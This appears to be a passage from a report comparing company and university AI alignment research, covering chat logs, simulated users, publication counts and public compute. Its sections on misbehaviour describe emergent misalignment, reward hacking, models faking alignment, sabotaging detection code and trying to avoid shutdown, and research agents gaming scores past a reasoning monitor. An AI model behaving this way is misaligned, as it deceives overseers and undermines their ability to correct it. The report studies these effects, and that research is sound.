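Only the researchers who did the hands-on analysis could see the Copilot conversations, and they cannot publish them. They released their prompts and tried the expertise ratings on 6,400 WildChat conversations, where the mix of expertise levels was similar. Other researchers can repeat the ratings on public data, but they can't check the reported link between expertise and satisfaction in the original logs. The Copilot logs had the advantage of covering a broader range of users than WildChat, which attracted many people who work with technology.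 Like the Bing Chat logs, the Copilot logs didn't let the researchers follow one person from session to session. Microsoft had good reasons to anonymise them, but this left the interns with less information about returning users than anyone can get from WildChat.

### Simulated users

Researchers training a model to ask better questions need someone to answer them. Many groups use a second language model as the user because it is cheap and can run continuously. *When and What to Ask* (2026) describes how to turn ordinary question-and-answer pairs into conversations with missing details. A simulated user can supply the details, and a judge model compares the assistant's questions with a list of them. The reward balances getting the correct answer against the number of questions asked.

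The reward has to include a penalty for asking questions, because interruptions don't bother a simulated user. In *From topology-optimization brief to solver-checked release* (2026), an agent had to turn 50 written engineering briefs into specifications for software that designs the shape of parts. It got 44 right without asking questions. With a stand-in user that always gave the correct answer, it got all 50 right but asked 59 questions, 45 of them about briefs that already contained everything it needed.

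Simulated users also behave differently from real ones. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters for training. They used reinforcement learning to train copies of a 3-billion-parameter assistant, changing only the simulated user. The simplest simulator was a language model given a goal and instructions to act like a person. Another was the same model, first fine-tuned on real users' messages from WildChat. Judge models scored each conversation knowing the user's goal, which the assistant had to work out.

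The Berkeley team then recruited 283 people to write something, such as a blog post or a personal statement, with two assistants side by side and choose the better reply at each turn. The assistant trained with the role-playing user won 50.6% of comparisons with the untrained one, no better than chance. The assistant trained with the WildChat simulator won 58.1%.

The assistant trained with the role-playing user had learned to satisfy an unrealistic user. Its score with that user rose from 69 to 89 out of 100, but with the WildChat simulator it reached only 73, compared with 83 for the assistant trained on that simulator. On a test built from real requests, assistants trained with larger role-playing models did no better, whereas a larger WildChat simulator raised the assistant's win rate over the untrained version from 68% to 75%. Starting from a real user's first message and giving the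 role-player a personality, such as impatience, closed only part of the gap.

So public logs can replace some contact with users during training. The assistants were small, though, and people judged their replies only on writing tasks. They also judged the replies as a whole, so the experiment doesn't show whether the better assistant asked better questions. Suh and colleagues had support from a Google research programme and used borrowed compute, but the logs that improved their assistant were free.

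In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) measured how closely simulated users resemble people. At Carnegie Mellon, 451 participants and 31 simulators played customers in the same 165 airline and shop tasks, always with the same AI agent. The researchers combined measures of style, information given, clarification, reactions to errors, task success and ratings into an index from 0 to 100. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another.

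The differences make simulators particularly unreliable for research on clarification. Very short messages made up 29% of people's turns but only 1% of GPT-4o's. GPT-4o expressed uncertainty twice as often as people did, even when its instructions were clear. Most general-purpose simulators also volunteered more information and complained less, so the agent had fewer misunderstandings to resolve. The agent completed 63.6% of tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulators, so a developer who relied on the simulators would overestimate how well it worked with customers.

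Zhou and colleagues' results seem to conflict with Berkeley's, but the two teams tested different tasks. UserLM-8B, which other researchers had trained on WildChat users' messages, scored only 62.0 on the index and sometimes introduced itself as a customer service agent. The Carnegie Mellon tasks required the simulator to stick to an assigned problem, which UserLM-8B did badly, while the Berkeley tasks were open-ended writing, which is common in WildChat. A simulator probably needs real conversations from the setting it imitates, and companies hold most of the real customer service conversations.

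*SimulatorArena* (2025) is more favourable, arguing that simulators can be an effective, cheap substitute for people in evaluation. Zhou and colleagues cite its finding that simulators with profiles of particular users agree better with human ratings. They recommend using simulators to compare many agents quickly, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the ranking holds. This is a sensible approach for a university, because the human part might need only a few hundred sessions. However, the participants in Zhou and colleagues' study acted out assigned problems, so even a human check of this kind doesn't show how people behave when their own flight is at stake.

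### Laboratory studies

A simulated user also can't show how being asked a question affects a person. *Is That Clear?* (2026) reports a user study of what people do after an assistant asks them for clarification. Its explanation draws on Clark's idea that people stop checking once they think they have understood each other well enough. Someone who tells an assistant that they want to install a part themselves may feel that this decision is settled, even if the assistant then recommends a part that arrives after their deadline. Asking could therefore make people trust a bad answer more. The questions may instead lead to answers that suit people better. Because the study took its measurements afterwards, it can't determine which process was at work.

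In *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), participants worked on a shared task with GPT-4.1. The design lets researchers measure whether a person and the model become more efficient as they settle on names for things, as two people do. The results apply only to GPT-4.1, but another group could repeat the study with a newer model. It would need participants and ordinary API access, not company logs.

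### Perceptual and factual grounding

University work on the other senses of grounding depends on different resources. For perceptual grounding with robots, the main limits are equipment and people's time. In 2024, researchers at 13 institutions published DROID, a collection of 76,000 recordings of people steering robot arms through everyday tasks, paired with written instructions. Fifty people spent a year making the recordings, which total about 350 hours. Sharing the work gave universities a collection that none of them could easily have made alone. In the same year, the start-up Physical Intelligence trained its first general robot model on about 10,000 hours of recordings, about 29 times as much.

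Research on factual grounding is limited by access to documents and expert judgment, and publishing OpenAI's chat logs wouldn't remove either limit. OpenScholar, a system that the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI released in 2024, searches 45 million open-access papers and cites them in its answers. It runs on a model with 8 billion parameters, so compute is a modest obstacle. But it can't search papers that publishers keep behind paywalls, and only specialists can tell whether a cited paper supports a claim in their field.

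### Which questions need private logs

Researchers can measure how often people and models use grounding acts by carefully annotating public logs alone. They need about 3,000 labelled messages to estimate a rate of 2% to within half a percentage point. The Ubuntu annotators labelled roughly 95 turns an hour, so at that speed each annotator would need about 32 hours and cost less than $600. This annotation would settle most of the doubt about the clarification figures in the Rifts study, at least for WildChat.

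A laboratory study can answer some questions that logs can't, because the researcher can ask participants afterwards what they thought the assistant had understood. People who wrongly think the assistant understood them won't correct it, so the log will look like a successful conversation.

Researchers need private logs to support claims about a particular product's users and to study misunderstandings that are too rare for public collections. If an assistant misses a sign of suicidal thoughts in one conversation in 100,000, WildChat's 3.2 million conversations would contain about 32 cases, and possibly none from the groups most at risk. Researchers can also use private logs to check whether a result from WildChat's technically minded users holds for everyone else, which was the most useful application of private logs in the Microsoft studies.

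Researchers studying how understanding develops between one person and an assistant over months need logs that link that person's sessions. A company could give approved researchers such logs with a random number in place of each user's name. But the longer a linked history is, the easier it is to work out whose it is, so access to these logs needs stricter supervision than access to a sample of separate conversations.

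## Where alignment research is done

Only about one in ten safety papers at three leading machine-learning conferences has an author from Google DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic. But company papers receive many more citations on average, and a few well-known experiments used training environments or unreleased models that nobody outside the company could have obtained.

### Counts of conference papers

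A classification published in 2026 covers all 55,794 papers that the conferences ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS had accepted since 2019. The language model DeepSeek V4 Flash sorted the papers by title and abstract, and placed 2,328 (4.2%) in a class for AI safety, which includes alignment. Separate classes covered reliability and explanation, ethics and fairness, and general capabilities. Safety's share rose from 0.3% in 2019 (9 papers) to 1.5% in 2023 (101 papers) and 8.3% in 2026 (999 papers), with that year's NeurIPS still to come. Researchers who once called their subject robustness may now call it safety, but this relabelling probably can't explain most of the 25-fold increase.

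Interpretability is the largest subject, with 657 papers, followed by training methods for alignment, with 457. Together they make up 48% of the total. Universities can do much of this work on open-weight models. Only 53 papers were classified as research on monitoring models, 9 as control research, and 5 as research on "model organisms", which are models that researchers train to misbehave so that they can study the result.

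The ranking of organisations behind these papers changes greatly with how the papers are counted. When each paper counts only for the organisation that seems to have led it, MATS comes first with 48 papers, followed by Mila, an academic institute in Montreal, with 46 and Google DeepMind with 42. When a paper counts for every organisation its authors belong to, Google DeepMind has 107, OpenAI 74 and Anthropic 51.

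The rankings differ because company researchers often mentor or join projects that other people lead. The first ranking credits a company only if its own staff led the paper, but it credits a fellowship programme even if the programme appears only in the acknowledgements. A MATS fellow's paper with a DeepMind mentor as co-author therefore counts for MATS in the first ranking and for DeepMind in the second. The first ranking also favours Mila, because the model that assigned the papers applied a looser standard to organisations that aren't companies.

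Much of the recent growth comes from people with no visible link to the established safety organisations. The project listed these organisations and safety funders, then searched the papers for them. It found a link in five of the nine safety papers from 2019, and in 150 of the 954 papers from 2026 whose full text it could retrieve.

Universities probably wrote most of the other 804, but not all. Papers from a company missing from the list would also count as unlinked, and the search could miss a funder named deep in an appendix. Universities also wrote some of the linked papers. Open Philanthropy alone appears in the acknowledgements of 120 papers across all years, and many of its grants go to academics.

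Conference counts leave out rejected papers, workshop papers, preprints and blog posts, through which companies publish a good deal of alignment work. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*, for example, publishes full experimental reports, including one on AI agents that look for ways to train a strong model using supervision from a weaker one. The count also omits language-processing conferences, where much of the research on conversational grounding appears.

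### Companies and universities compared

Chesterman and Loy's point about corporate safety research, mentioned earlier, rests on *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025), which compares companies and universities directly. The study started with 9,439 papers on generative AI, dated January 2020 to March 2025, from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities (Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Washington). It then used a keyword search and a language model to select 1,178 papers on safety and reliability.

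Many papers have authors from several institutions, so the team divided credit for each paper among the institutions in proportion to the number of authors from each. *Navigating Rifts* would count as four-fifths of a Microsoft paper and one-fifth of a Stanford paper. On this count, the universities have 3,578 papers, of which 438 (12%) concern safety and reliability, and the companies have 1,527, of which 255 (17%) do. The companies devote a larger share of their output to safety and reliability, although the universities publish more papers on it.

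The companies' generative AI papers received 119,845 citations, an average of 78 per paper, compared with 78,858, or 22 per paper, for the universities. In safety and reliability research alone, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations than any of the six universities. After adjusting for topic, the odds of being among the 1% most cited papers were about 4.5 times as high for a company paper as for a university paper.

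Strauss and colleagues conclude that the companies are concentrating more and more on alignment and pre-release testing, and that only the universities now do research on ethics and bias. They also searched all the papers for keywords in eight areas where deployed systems could do harm.

| Area | University papers (share of total) | Company papers (share of total) | University citations | Company citations |
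|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 53 (1.5%) | 9 (0.6%) | 880 | 1,239 |
| Misinformation | 53 (1.5%) | 8 (0.5%) | 1,385 | 548 |
| Accuracy, such as invented facts | 28 (0.8%) | 24 (1.6%) | 282 | 971 |
| Finance | 36 (1.0%) | 9 (0.6%) | 1,737 | 1,748 |
| Disclosure and auditing | 15 (0.4%) | 7 (0.5%) | 226 | 122 |
| Behaviour, such as flattery and persuasion | 16 (0.4%) | 6 (0.4%) | 198 | 581 |
| Commercial uses, such as hiring | 16 (0.4%) | 5 (0.3%) | 279 | 39 |
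| Copyright | 3 (0.1%) | 2 (0.1%) | 41 | 19 |

The team reports that these areas account for about 6% of university papers and 4% of company papers, and describes the companies' neglect as severe. But in the table, the difference comes from medicine and misinformation. The other six areas account for 3.2% of university papers and 3.5% of company papers. Universities often have medical schools and hospitals, which may explain part of the gap in medicine. The low figures for both groups seem more important than the difference between them.

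Part of the main finding also results from how the study categorized papers. Its alignment category has "pre-deployment" in its name, and each paper could belong to only one category. Several papers on flattery, a problem for users of released products, were placed in alignment and so counted as work on unreleased models. In a test, the team used two language models to estimate that only 15% to 35% of papers dealt substantively with systems in use, and the proportion seems to have been similar for companies and universities. None of the keywords would identify a paper on clarifying questions or conversational repairs.

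The sample limits the results too, because six leading American universities can't represent universities in general and Google accounts for 63% of the company papers. A few famous papers strongly affect the citation averages. For example, the data omit OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, which had about 13,000 citations and would raise OpenAI's total by almost three-quarters. The study is also becoming dated, because three-quarters of the safety papers in the conference classification are from 2025 or 2026.

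Universities have a much larger share in figures for AI research as a whole. Stanford HAI attributes 68.1% of 2024 AI publications with known affiliations to academia and 11.5% to industry. It also reports that the number of industry papers among the year's 100 most cited AI papers fell from 19 in 2022 to 6 in 2024.

That fall doesn't necessarily contradict the companies' lead in citations, because the industry figure must leave out papers that companies wrote with other institutions. Google alone had authors on seven of the 100 papers for 2024, more than the six counted for industry, and Microsoft had authors on five. Companies may be writing fewer influential papers by themselves and more with universities. The ranking for 2024 will also change as citations accumulate.

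### Preference training at OpenAI and Stanford

Individual projects show more about resources than these totals do. For example, OpenAI and Stanford worked on the same problem about a year apart, each using the resources it had.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT. Forty contractors wrote example answers to about 13,000 requests and ranked the model's answers to about 33,000. OpenAI trained a reward model on the rankings, then used reinforcement learning on another 31,000 requests. Most of the requests came from people trying earlier versions on OpenAI's website, where the company notified them that it might use their data for training.

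The contractors preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to answers from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. They preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time. On tasks where the answer should have come only from the supplied text, InstructGPT made up information about half as often as GPT-3 (21% compared with 41%).

Another comparison shows the value of training on customers' requests. Ouyang and colleagues trained GPT-3 on two public collections of language tasks with written instructions. Against the same baseline, InstructGPT won 73.4% of comparisons, while models trained on the public collections won 26.8% and 29.8%. The public tasks differed from what customers wanted. Customers asked the model to write something in about 46% of their requests, and to classify text or answer questions about a given passage in only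 about 6%. The contractors' judgments also contributed to InstructGPT's lead, so the customers' requests don't account for all of it.

A university could have trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model in 2022, but it would have had to invent the requests or recruit people to write them. It couldn't have repeated the work on the largest model, because OpenAI hadn't released GPT-3's parameters.

The Stanford team simplified the training. OpenAI's reinforcement learning raised the reward while keeping the chat model close to its starting point, the reference model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, use an exact relation between the reward and the best model that this process could produce:

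r(x, y) = β ln(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β ln Z(x)

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the trained model gives answer y to request x, and π_ref(y|x) is the reference model's probability. A larger β keeps the trained model closer to the reference. Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer, which would take far too long to calculate. But the formula for preferences given earlier uses only the difference between two rewards, and Z(x) is the same for both answers to a request. It therefore cancels:

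P(a preferred to b) = σ(β ln(π(a|x) / π_ref(a|x)) − β ln(π(b|x) / π_ref(b|x)))

In the example of Thursday's talk, answer a is the question "Have you written it yet?" and answer b is the twelve paragraphs. Before training, the model is identical to the reference, so both logarithms are zero and the formula gives 0.5. Suppose training makes answer a 100 times as likely and answer b one hundredth as likely. With β at 0.1, the difference is 0.1 × (4.6 + 4.6), or 0.92, and the probability rises to 0.72. Small changes per token can produce changes this large because an answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If answer b has 1,000 tokens, each needs to become only about 0.5% less likely on average.

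Direct preference optimization adjusts the chat model directly to make raters' choices more probable, at a small fraction of the cost of reinforcement learning. Rafailov and colleagues report that it matched or beat reinforcement learning on summaries and single-turn dialogue. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) credits it with making preference training much simpler to implement and more stable.

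A university could do this work because it did not need its own users or contractors. The Stanford result depended on a mathematical idea and on preference data that OpenAI and Anthropic had published, which the team used for the summaries and dialogue.

### Misbehaviour that spreads

In 2025 and 2026, researchers inside and outside companies studied how training a model in one fault can produce others. Betley and colleagues, who came mainly from several universities and a small nonprofit, Truthful AI, are known for discovering this effect, called emergent misalignment. In the experiment described earlier, they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote insecure code without telling the user. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time on eight open-ended questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, while the original model gave none.

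The team then changed the training requests so that the user asked for insecure code for a security class. The code stayed the same, but the effect disappeared, so the model had apparently learned from the deception as well as the flaws in the code.

A university could have run this experiment through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. The team also found a weaker effect in an open-weight Qwen model with 32 billion parameters. One training pass through all 6,000 examples would take about 0.4 H100-hours by the 6ND formula if each had 500 tokens, but full fine-tuning would need several chips to hold the model in memory.

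Because the experiment was cheap, other researchers could soon vary it. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) describes later work that replaced the code with bad medical advice, risky financial advice or recommendations for extreme sports. The effect appeared in Qwen, Llama and Gemma models, and adding one very small set of parameters was enough to cause it. A model with this fault can still refuse a direct request for something harmful, so a standard safety test may miss it.

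Some of the follow-up work requires access to a model's internals, so outsiders can do it only on open-weight models. For example, *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) uses the activations that test questions produce in models before the narrow fine-tuning to partly predict which questions will get misaligned answers afterwards.

In November 2025, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, published a related experiment that no university could have done in the same form. They studied reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in the test instead of doing the task. For example, a coding model might make the test program stop early and report success. The team added documents about such tricks to a model's training text, then trained the model by reinforcement learning in real coding environments that Anthropic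 had used for Claude and knew to be vulnerable.

As the model learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in ways it had not been trained to. It pretended to be aligned and cooperated with malicious users. When asked to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time. Ordinary safety training made it behave well in chat, but it still misbehaved when working as an agent. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting worked better. It still cheated, but most of the other misbehaviour did not appear.

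The resource that mattered was the company's own training environments, which let the team show that the effect can arise in the kind of training that produces a commercial model. The results don't show how often it does, because the team had chosen vulnerable environments and taught the model about the tricks beforehand.

Outside researchers had already studied part of the same question. In August 2025, Taylor and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 and open-weight Qwen models on about a thousand examples of harmless reward hacking, such as stuffing a text with the words an evaluator was looking for. Afterwards, GPT-4.1 wrote that it wanted to rule and tried to avoid being shut down. A university can therefore study whether reward hacking spreads to other behaviour and test remedies, but it needs the developer's help to find out whether this happened to a particular commercial model.

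### Automated alignment researchers

A university could have done most of the work in an Anthropic study from August 2026, but only the company could have done the rest. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 try to improve small open-weight models, each with one of ten faults, including flattery, deception and compliance with disguised harmful requests. For each fault, five copies of Claude worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, reading the literature, proposing training methods and sharing their results. Each method was limited to about 30 minutes of training on one H200 chip.

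The team scored a method by how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result it closed on each of three to five benchmarks:

closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

It then combined the results with a geometric mean, which is lower than the ordinary average when progress is uneven. If a method closes 90%, 80% and 10% of the gap on three benchmarks, the ordinary average is 60% but the geometric mean is 42%. A method that made no progress on one benchmark scored zero. The team also rejected methods that clearly reduced the model's general abilities, and tested the best ones on a benchmark it had not disclosed to Claude.

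According to Anthropic's summary, the best methods closed 26% to 96% of the gap, depending on the fault. For all ten faults, the best method also improved the model on the hidden benchmark. The improvements carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger.

Anthropic's summary reports that Claude closed 85% of the gap on deception while human researchers closed 20%, but the human figure is an average over six people's proposals. It also puts Claude's best method only 20% ahead of the best human one. The 28 people in the study had up to eight hours each and couldn't test or revise their ideas, whereas Claude could choose the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems and don't treat this as a direct comparison. Still, the result suggests that trying many methods cheaply can make up for having fewer experienced researchers.

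A university could have afforded this study. Five copies of Claude cost $960 for 48 hours, at the study's figure of $4 an hour per copy. Training 150 models for half an hour each would add about $190 at the H100 rent assumed earlier, or somewhat more on an H200, and running the tests would cost extra. By comparison, paying 28 people $150 an hour for eight hours would cost about $34,000. Anthropic also published the code, but a university would still depend on a company for the agent, since the study used a commercial model to do the research.

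The remaining experiment needed an unreleased model, an early version of Opus 4.8 that hadn't been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. The team asked Claude Sonnet 5 to correct all ten faults in it. In about 60 hours, Sonnet tested more than 50 sets of training data. The best set, with about 2,400 examples, closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. Anthropic calls this roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its usual procedure. That comparison favours Sonnet's method, because the usual training has to cover far more than ten faults, and Sonnet was optimising for the same automated audit that measured its success.

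Claude's agents also broke the rules in 39 of 1,601 attempts, most often by resubmitting an unchanged model in the hope of getting a higher score by chance. A monitor found these cases partly by reading the agents' written reasoning, a method that may not work with a model that hides its intentions.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that even honest automated researchers could make systematic errors that neither they nor their supervisors notice, because people find the results of much alignment research hard to judge. Developers would then be confident in a model that wasn't aligned. Chen and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing faults that already had good benchmarks.

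If automated research works mainly where good benchmarks exist, building benchmarks becomes a more valuable use of researchers' time. Universities are well placed to build them for faults that show up in a single answer, but benchmarks for misunderstandings that show up only in what users do next require conversations with real users. None of the ten faults in the study was a failure to ask for clarification, though one, answering confidently without signalling uncertainty, is similar.

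### Why the work divides this way

Anthropic had the resources to run the production experiment and Stanford didn't, but this difference doesn't explain what companies leave out. Chatbot operators hold nearly all usage records, so if resources alone determined what each side studied, companies would publish more than universities about deployed systems, but Strauss and colleagues found no such lead.

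The low number of such papers from universities does fit a lack of resources. When students from Stanford and Maryland got access to Microsoft's logs, they used them to study misunderstandings. Two projects are weak evidence, and Microsoft chose whom to admit, but they suggest that some academics would do this work if they had the data. Compute seems a less likely obstacle because most published papers use few GPUs.

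Strauss and colleagues attribute the companies' record mainly to incentives. Detailed logs can reveal bias or manipulation, and publishing such findings may help someone sue the company. This is plausible, but the study counts publications, so it can't show whether companies avoid the research or do it without publishing. Meta's papers on user feedback show that at least one company studies its deployed assistants closely, though mainly to make them more engaging.

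In the journal version, *Real-world gaps in AI governance research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2026) attribute the decline in attention to deployment to concern about existential risk from future AI as well as commercial pressures. They support the claim about existential risk with a short history of where the ideas came from, but do not test what changed researchers' choices. One could test this explanation by comparing researchers' topics before and after they took money from a funder with this concern. Such funders can have directly influenced only some of the work, since Open Philanthropy's 120 papers are about 5% of the safety papers in the conference classification.

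People who move between companies and universities may carry topics with them, making the two sides' research more alike. Zhao, Zhao and Zhang (2026), in *Quantifying the Knowledge Proximity Between Academic and Industry Research*, compared academic and company papers on language processing from 2000 to 2022. They measured how often each side named particular methods, tools, datasets and metrics, and how close the texts were in meaning. By both measures, the two became more similar, especially after major technical changes.

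The result weakens any claim that universities and companies now work in isolation from each other, but it doesn't show that staff movement made their research more similar. Their research would also become more similar if both downloaded the same models and used the same benchmarks. Two papers can use the same model and benchmark to study different questions. The data also end in 2022, when few people outside the companies worked on chat assistants.

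Some of the apparent division comes from where people publish. Doctoral students need conference papers to get jobs, while companies can reach their readers by posting reports on their own websites. Companies also report many alignment tests in system cards, the documents that accompany new models, which Strauss and colleagues exclude from their data. Counting only conference papers therefore understates companies' share of the research, and counting all papers still misses some of their testing.

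The answer depends heavily on how papers are counted. The August 2026 study, for example, had three authors, of whom one was an Anthropic fellow, one worked at Anthropic and one was at Berkeley. Strauss and colleagues' method would count it as two-thirds company and one-third university. The conference classification's first ranking would probably count it entirely for Anthropic, but only if one of the three conferences accepted it.

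## Public compute and openly built models

Governments give universities access to chips through public computing programmes, and some developers release free models that universities can run on them. These programmes and models make up for much of what universities lack in compute and model access. They help much less with the lack of user feedback, because neither gives universities users to collect it from.

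### Public computing programmes

The main American programme is the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which the National Science Foundation (NSF) launched as a pilot in January 2024. It gives researchers time on existing university supercomputers and access to services that companies contribute. *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, Michael and colleagues, 2026) lists 1,360 H100-class chips at five centres and nearly 900 older A100s. Some of the NAIRR machines also serve other programmes. Harvard's cluster alone has 1,144 GPUs.

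Researchers at American universities and nonprofits can apply for computing time if their project involves AI, and they must make the results public. A full request requires a three-page proposal. Applicants get an answer within three months, setting up an account takes another one to three weeks, and the group then has up to a year to use the time. A smaller start-up request gets an answer within two weeks.

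The NAIRR pilot didn't have the resources to support all of the roughly 50 proposals that had good reviews in its first round, according to FedScoop's *NSF, Energy announce first 35 projects*. By September 2026 the pilot had served about 900 research teams and educators (Bruch, 2026, *Strengthening America’s AI Ecosystem*). NSF is making the programme permanent and has awarded $35 million over five years for a centre to run it.

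NAIRR doesn't reserve computing time for alignment. One of its six focus areas combines interpretability, security and trust with AI for scientific discovery. *Overview of NSF's Office of Advanced Cyberinfrastructure* (Antypas, 2025) highlights projects including a University of Washington study of how to remove backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave. NSF also lists an OpenAI pledge of up to $1 million in credits for research on safety, evaluation and effects on society.

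Britain's AI Research Resource (AIRR) is larger. It has 5,448 Nvidia chips in Isambard-AI at Bristol and 1,024 Intel chips in Dawn at Cambridge, according to a minister's written answer to Parliament (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*). *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs* (Salmon, 2026) reports that the first stage cost £250 million and that the government plans to make AIRR twenty times as large by 2030. After about a year, Isambard-AI had up to 4,000 users.

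UKRI's *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers* describes a Gateway route that gives newcomers up to 10,000 GPU-hours for three months. In 2026, the UK government's *AI open access call* offered between 50,000 and 1.4 million GPU-hours per project from a total of about 8 million, roughly a sixth of what Isambard-AI can supply in a year. Universities, companies and public bodies could apply, but an academic project needed a leader at lecturer level or above. Applications closed on 17 July, and the first projects could start on 24 August. Applicants reviewed one another's proposals, and the organisers chose partly at random among the strong proposals.

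That call's priority areas include fusion, medicine and materials science, but not alignment. British alignment researchers have a separate route to compute through the Alignment Project, for which the UK government announced up to £5 million in Amazon cloud credits. At the $2.50 an hour assumed earlier, the full amount would pay for about 2.6 million H100-hours, although Amazon's ordinary prices are higher.

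The European Union and its partner countries buy supercomputers together through EuroHPC. The largest, JUPITER in Germany, has about 24,000 chips of the same type as Isambard-AI's. Researchers and companies in the participating countries can apply for computing time. In 2025 EuroHPC considered AI proposals every two months and offered fixed blocks of time, which on the larger machines came to more than 100,000 GPU-hours. It sorted its calls by project size and type of user, and reserved no time specifically for alignment. LUMI-AI, a new machine in Finland, should open in the second half of 2027 with up to ten times the AI capacity of the current one there, according to Lilly (2026) in *AMD Wins Massive $450M Contract To Power Europe's LUMI-AI Computer*.

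Some American states have their own public computing programmes. New York's Empire AI uses state and private money to run a shared machine in Buffalo for Columbia, Cornell, New York University, the state and city universities and several other members. Its first system had 96 H100s, and in 2025 it announced a second with 288 of the newer B200s, compared with the University of Florida's 504. Only researchers at member institutions can use Empire AI, and how much computing time they get and how long they wait for it depend largely on how their institution distributes its share. Empire AI's purpose is to support AI for the public good, which includes alignment research but doesn't give it priority.

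### What one allocation buys

Fifty thousand GPU-hours is a reasonable example of a substantial award. It was the minimum in the British open-access call, and *Requesting Resources via the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot* (Michael and Middelkoop, 2025) uses a request of that size as a model for applicants. It would probably be generous in the United States, where each NAIRR team would get about 33,000 GPU-hours if the teams had all 1,360 newer chips to themselves and about 360 teams joined each year.

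The award's 50,000 hours would keep just under six chips running continuously for a year. Renting that much chip time would cost $125,000. At the speed assumed earlier for an H100, the award provides 7.2 × 10²² FLOP. By the 6ND formula, that is enough to train one 7-billion-parameter model on 1.7 trillion tokens, or twelve such models on 140 billion tokens each.

An alignment group could do more with public compute by combining a few pre-training runs with many runs that need less compute. For instance, the group might run the experiment suggested earlier, adding Ubuntu help chats to a model's pre-training text to see whether it asks more clarifying questions, and then test whether any difference remains after preference training.

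| Step | Runs | H100-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-train with and without the extra conversations, three times each | 6 | 24,600 |
| Train each model on two sets of preferences by direct preference optimisation, five times per set | 60 | 240 |
| Do the same by reinforcement learning | 60 | 8,400 |
| Test all 120 resulting models on 10,000 answers each | 120 | 120 |
| Total | | 33,360 |

The planned runs would leave a third of the award for crashes and mistakes. An eight-chip server, the best that many university groups can get, would take almost six months to finish the same runs if nobody else used it.

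The AIRR award would provide only computing time, so the researchers would need a separate grant for the 5,000 human comparisons to judge the quality of the questions, which were priced earlier at about $8,000.

### What open-weight models restore

A research group can fine-tune an open-weight model, access its activations, and keep an exact copy. A company can alter or withdraw a model behind an API, and then nobody can repeat an experiment on it. A downloaded model gives the same probabilities for the same input years later, apart from small differences caused by chips and software.

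A downloadable model normally comes without its training data. A researcher can find and switch off a component that seems to make the model answer when it should ask for clarification, but without the data can't look up which examples produced that component. The developer also keeps private whatever it learned from users.

Open-weight models are usually somewhat weaker than the best closed ones. In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that they had been about three months behind on average, on an index that combines many benchmarks. A year earlier, using different measures, it had estimated a lag of about a year. The newer estimate predates the closed models of 2026, so it can't show whether the lag has since grown. It also covers only released models, and companies use their strongest models internally before releasing them.

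Researchers can still study flattery or failure to ask questions in open-weight models that lag slightly behind the strongest ones, because many older models show these behaviours. The lag matters more for abilities that may appear first in the strongest models, such as distinguishing a test from ordinary use. Benchmark scores may not capture these abilities, so an open-weight model could be three months behind on the index and further behind on the behaviour a researcher wants to study.

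### Fully open models

A fully open model gives researchers some of the training history they would otherwise lack. The Allen Institute published Olmo 3's weights, code, intermediate checkpoints, the text for each training stage and the post-training examples. It also offers a tool that searches the training text for passages matching the model's output.

Ettinger and colleagues estimate that the 32-billion-parameter reasoning version cost about $2.75 million, for 56 days on 1,024 H100s at $2 an hour each. That compute time comes to about 1.4 million GPU-hours, the most that one project could request in the British open-access call. The cost estimate excludes salaries and the many smaller experiments that came first.

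Apertus is a publicly funded, openly built language model. Two Swiss federal universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released it in September 2025 in versions with 8 and 70 billion parameters. They published the weights, the training code, intermediate checkpoints and the scripts for rebuilding the training data, which covers more than 1,000 languages. The team excluded sites that had opted out of AI crawling, including pages collected before the opt-out. For contested questions, a language model scored the answers against a charter the team based on Swiss constitutional values.

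The larger version took about 6 million GPU-hours, which would cost roughly $15 million at the rental price assumed earlier. It used 6.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about twice the total that CSET's *The NAIRR Pilot* estimated NAIRR had made available to AI projects in its first phase. Switzerland could do this because its national centre gave one project a large part of a very large machine. This would be difficult for a programme that divides its computing time among hundreds of groups.

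Xiao and Aranguri (2026) used published preference data to trace a fault in OLMo 2, Olmo 3's predecessor. After direct preference optimisation, the model complied with some dangerous requests when the user added a harmless formatting instruction. They measured how the model's activations differed between the preferred and rejected answers in each training pair, then looked for pairs whose difference resembled the change behind the fault.

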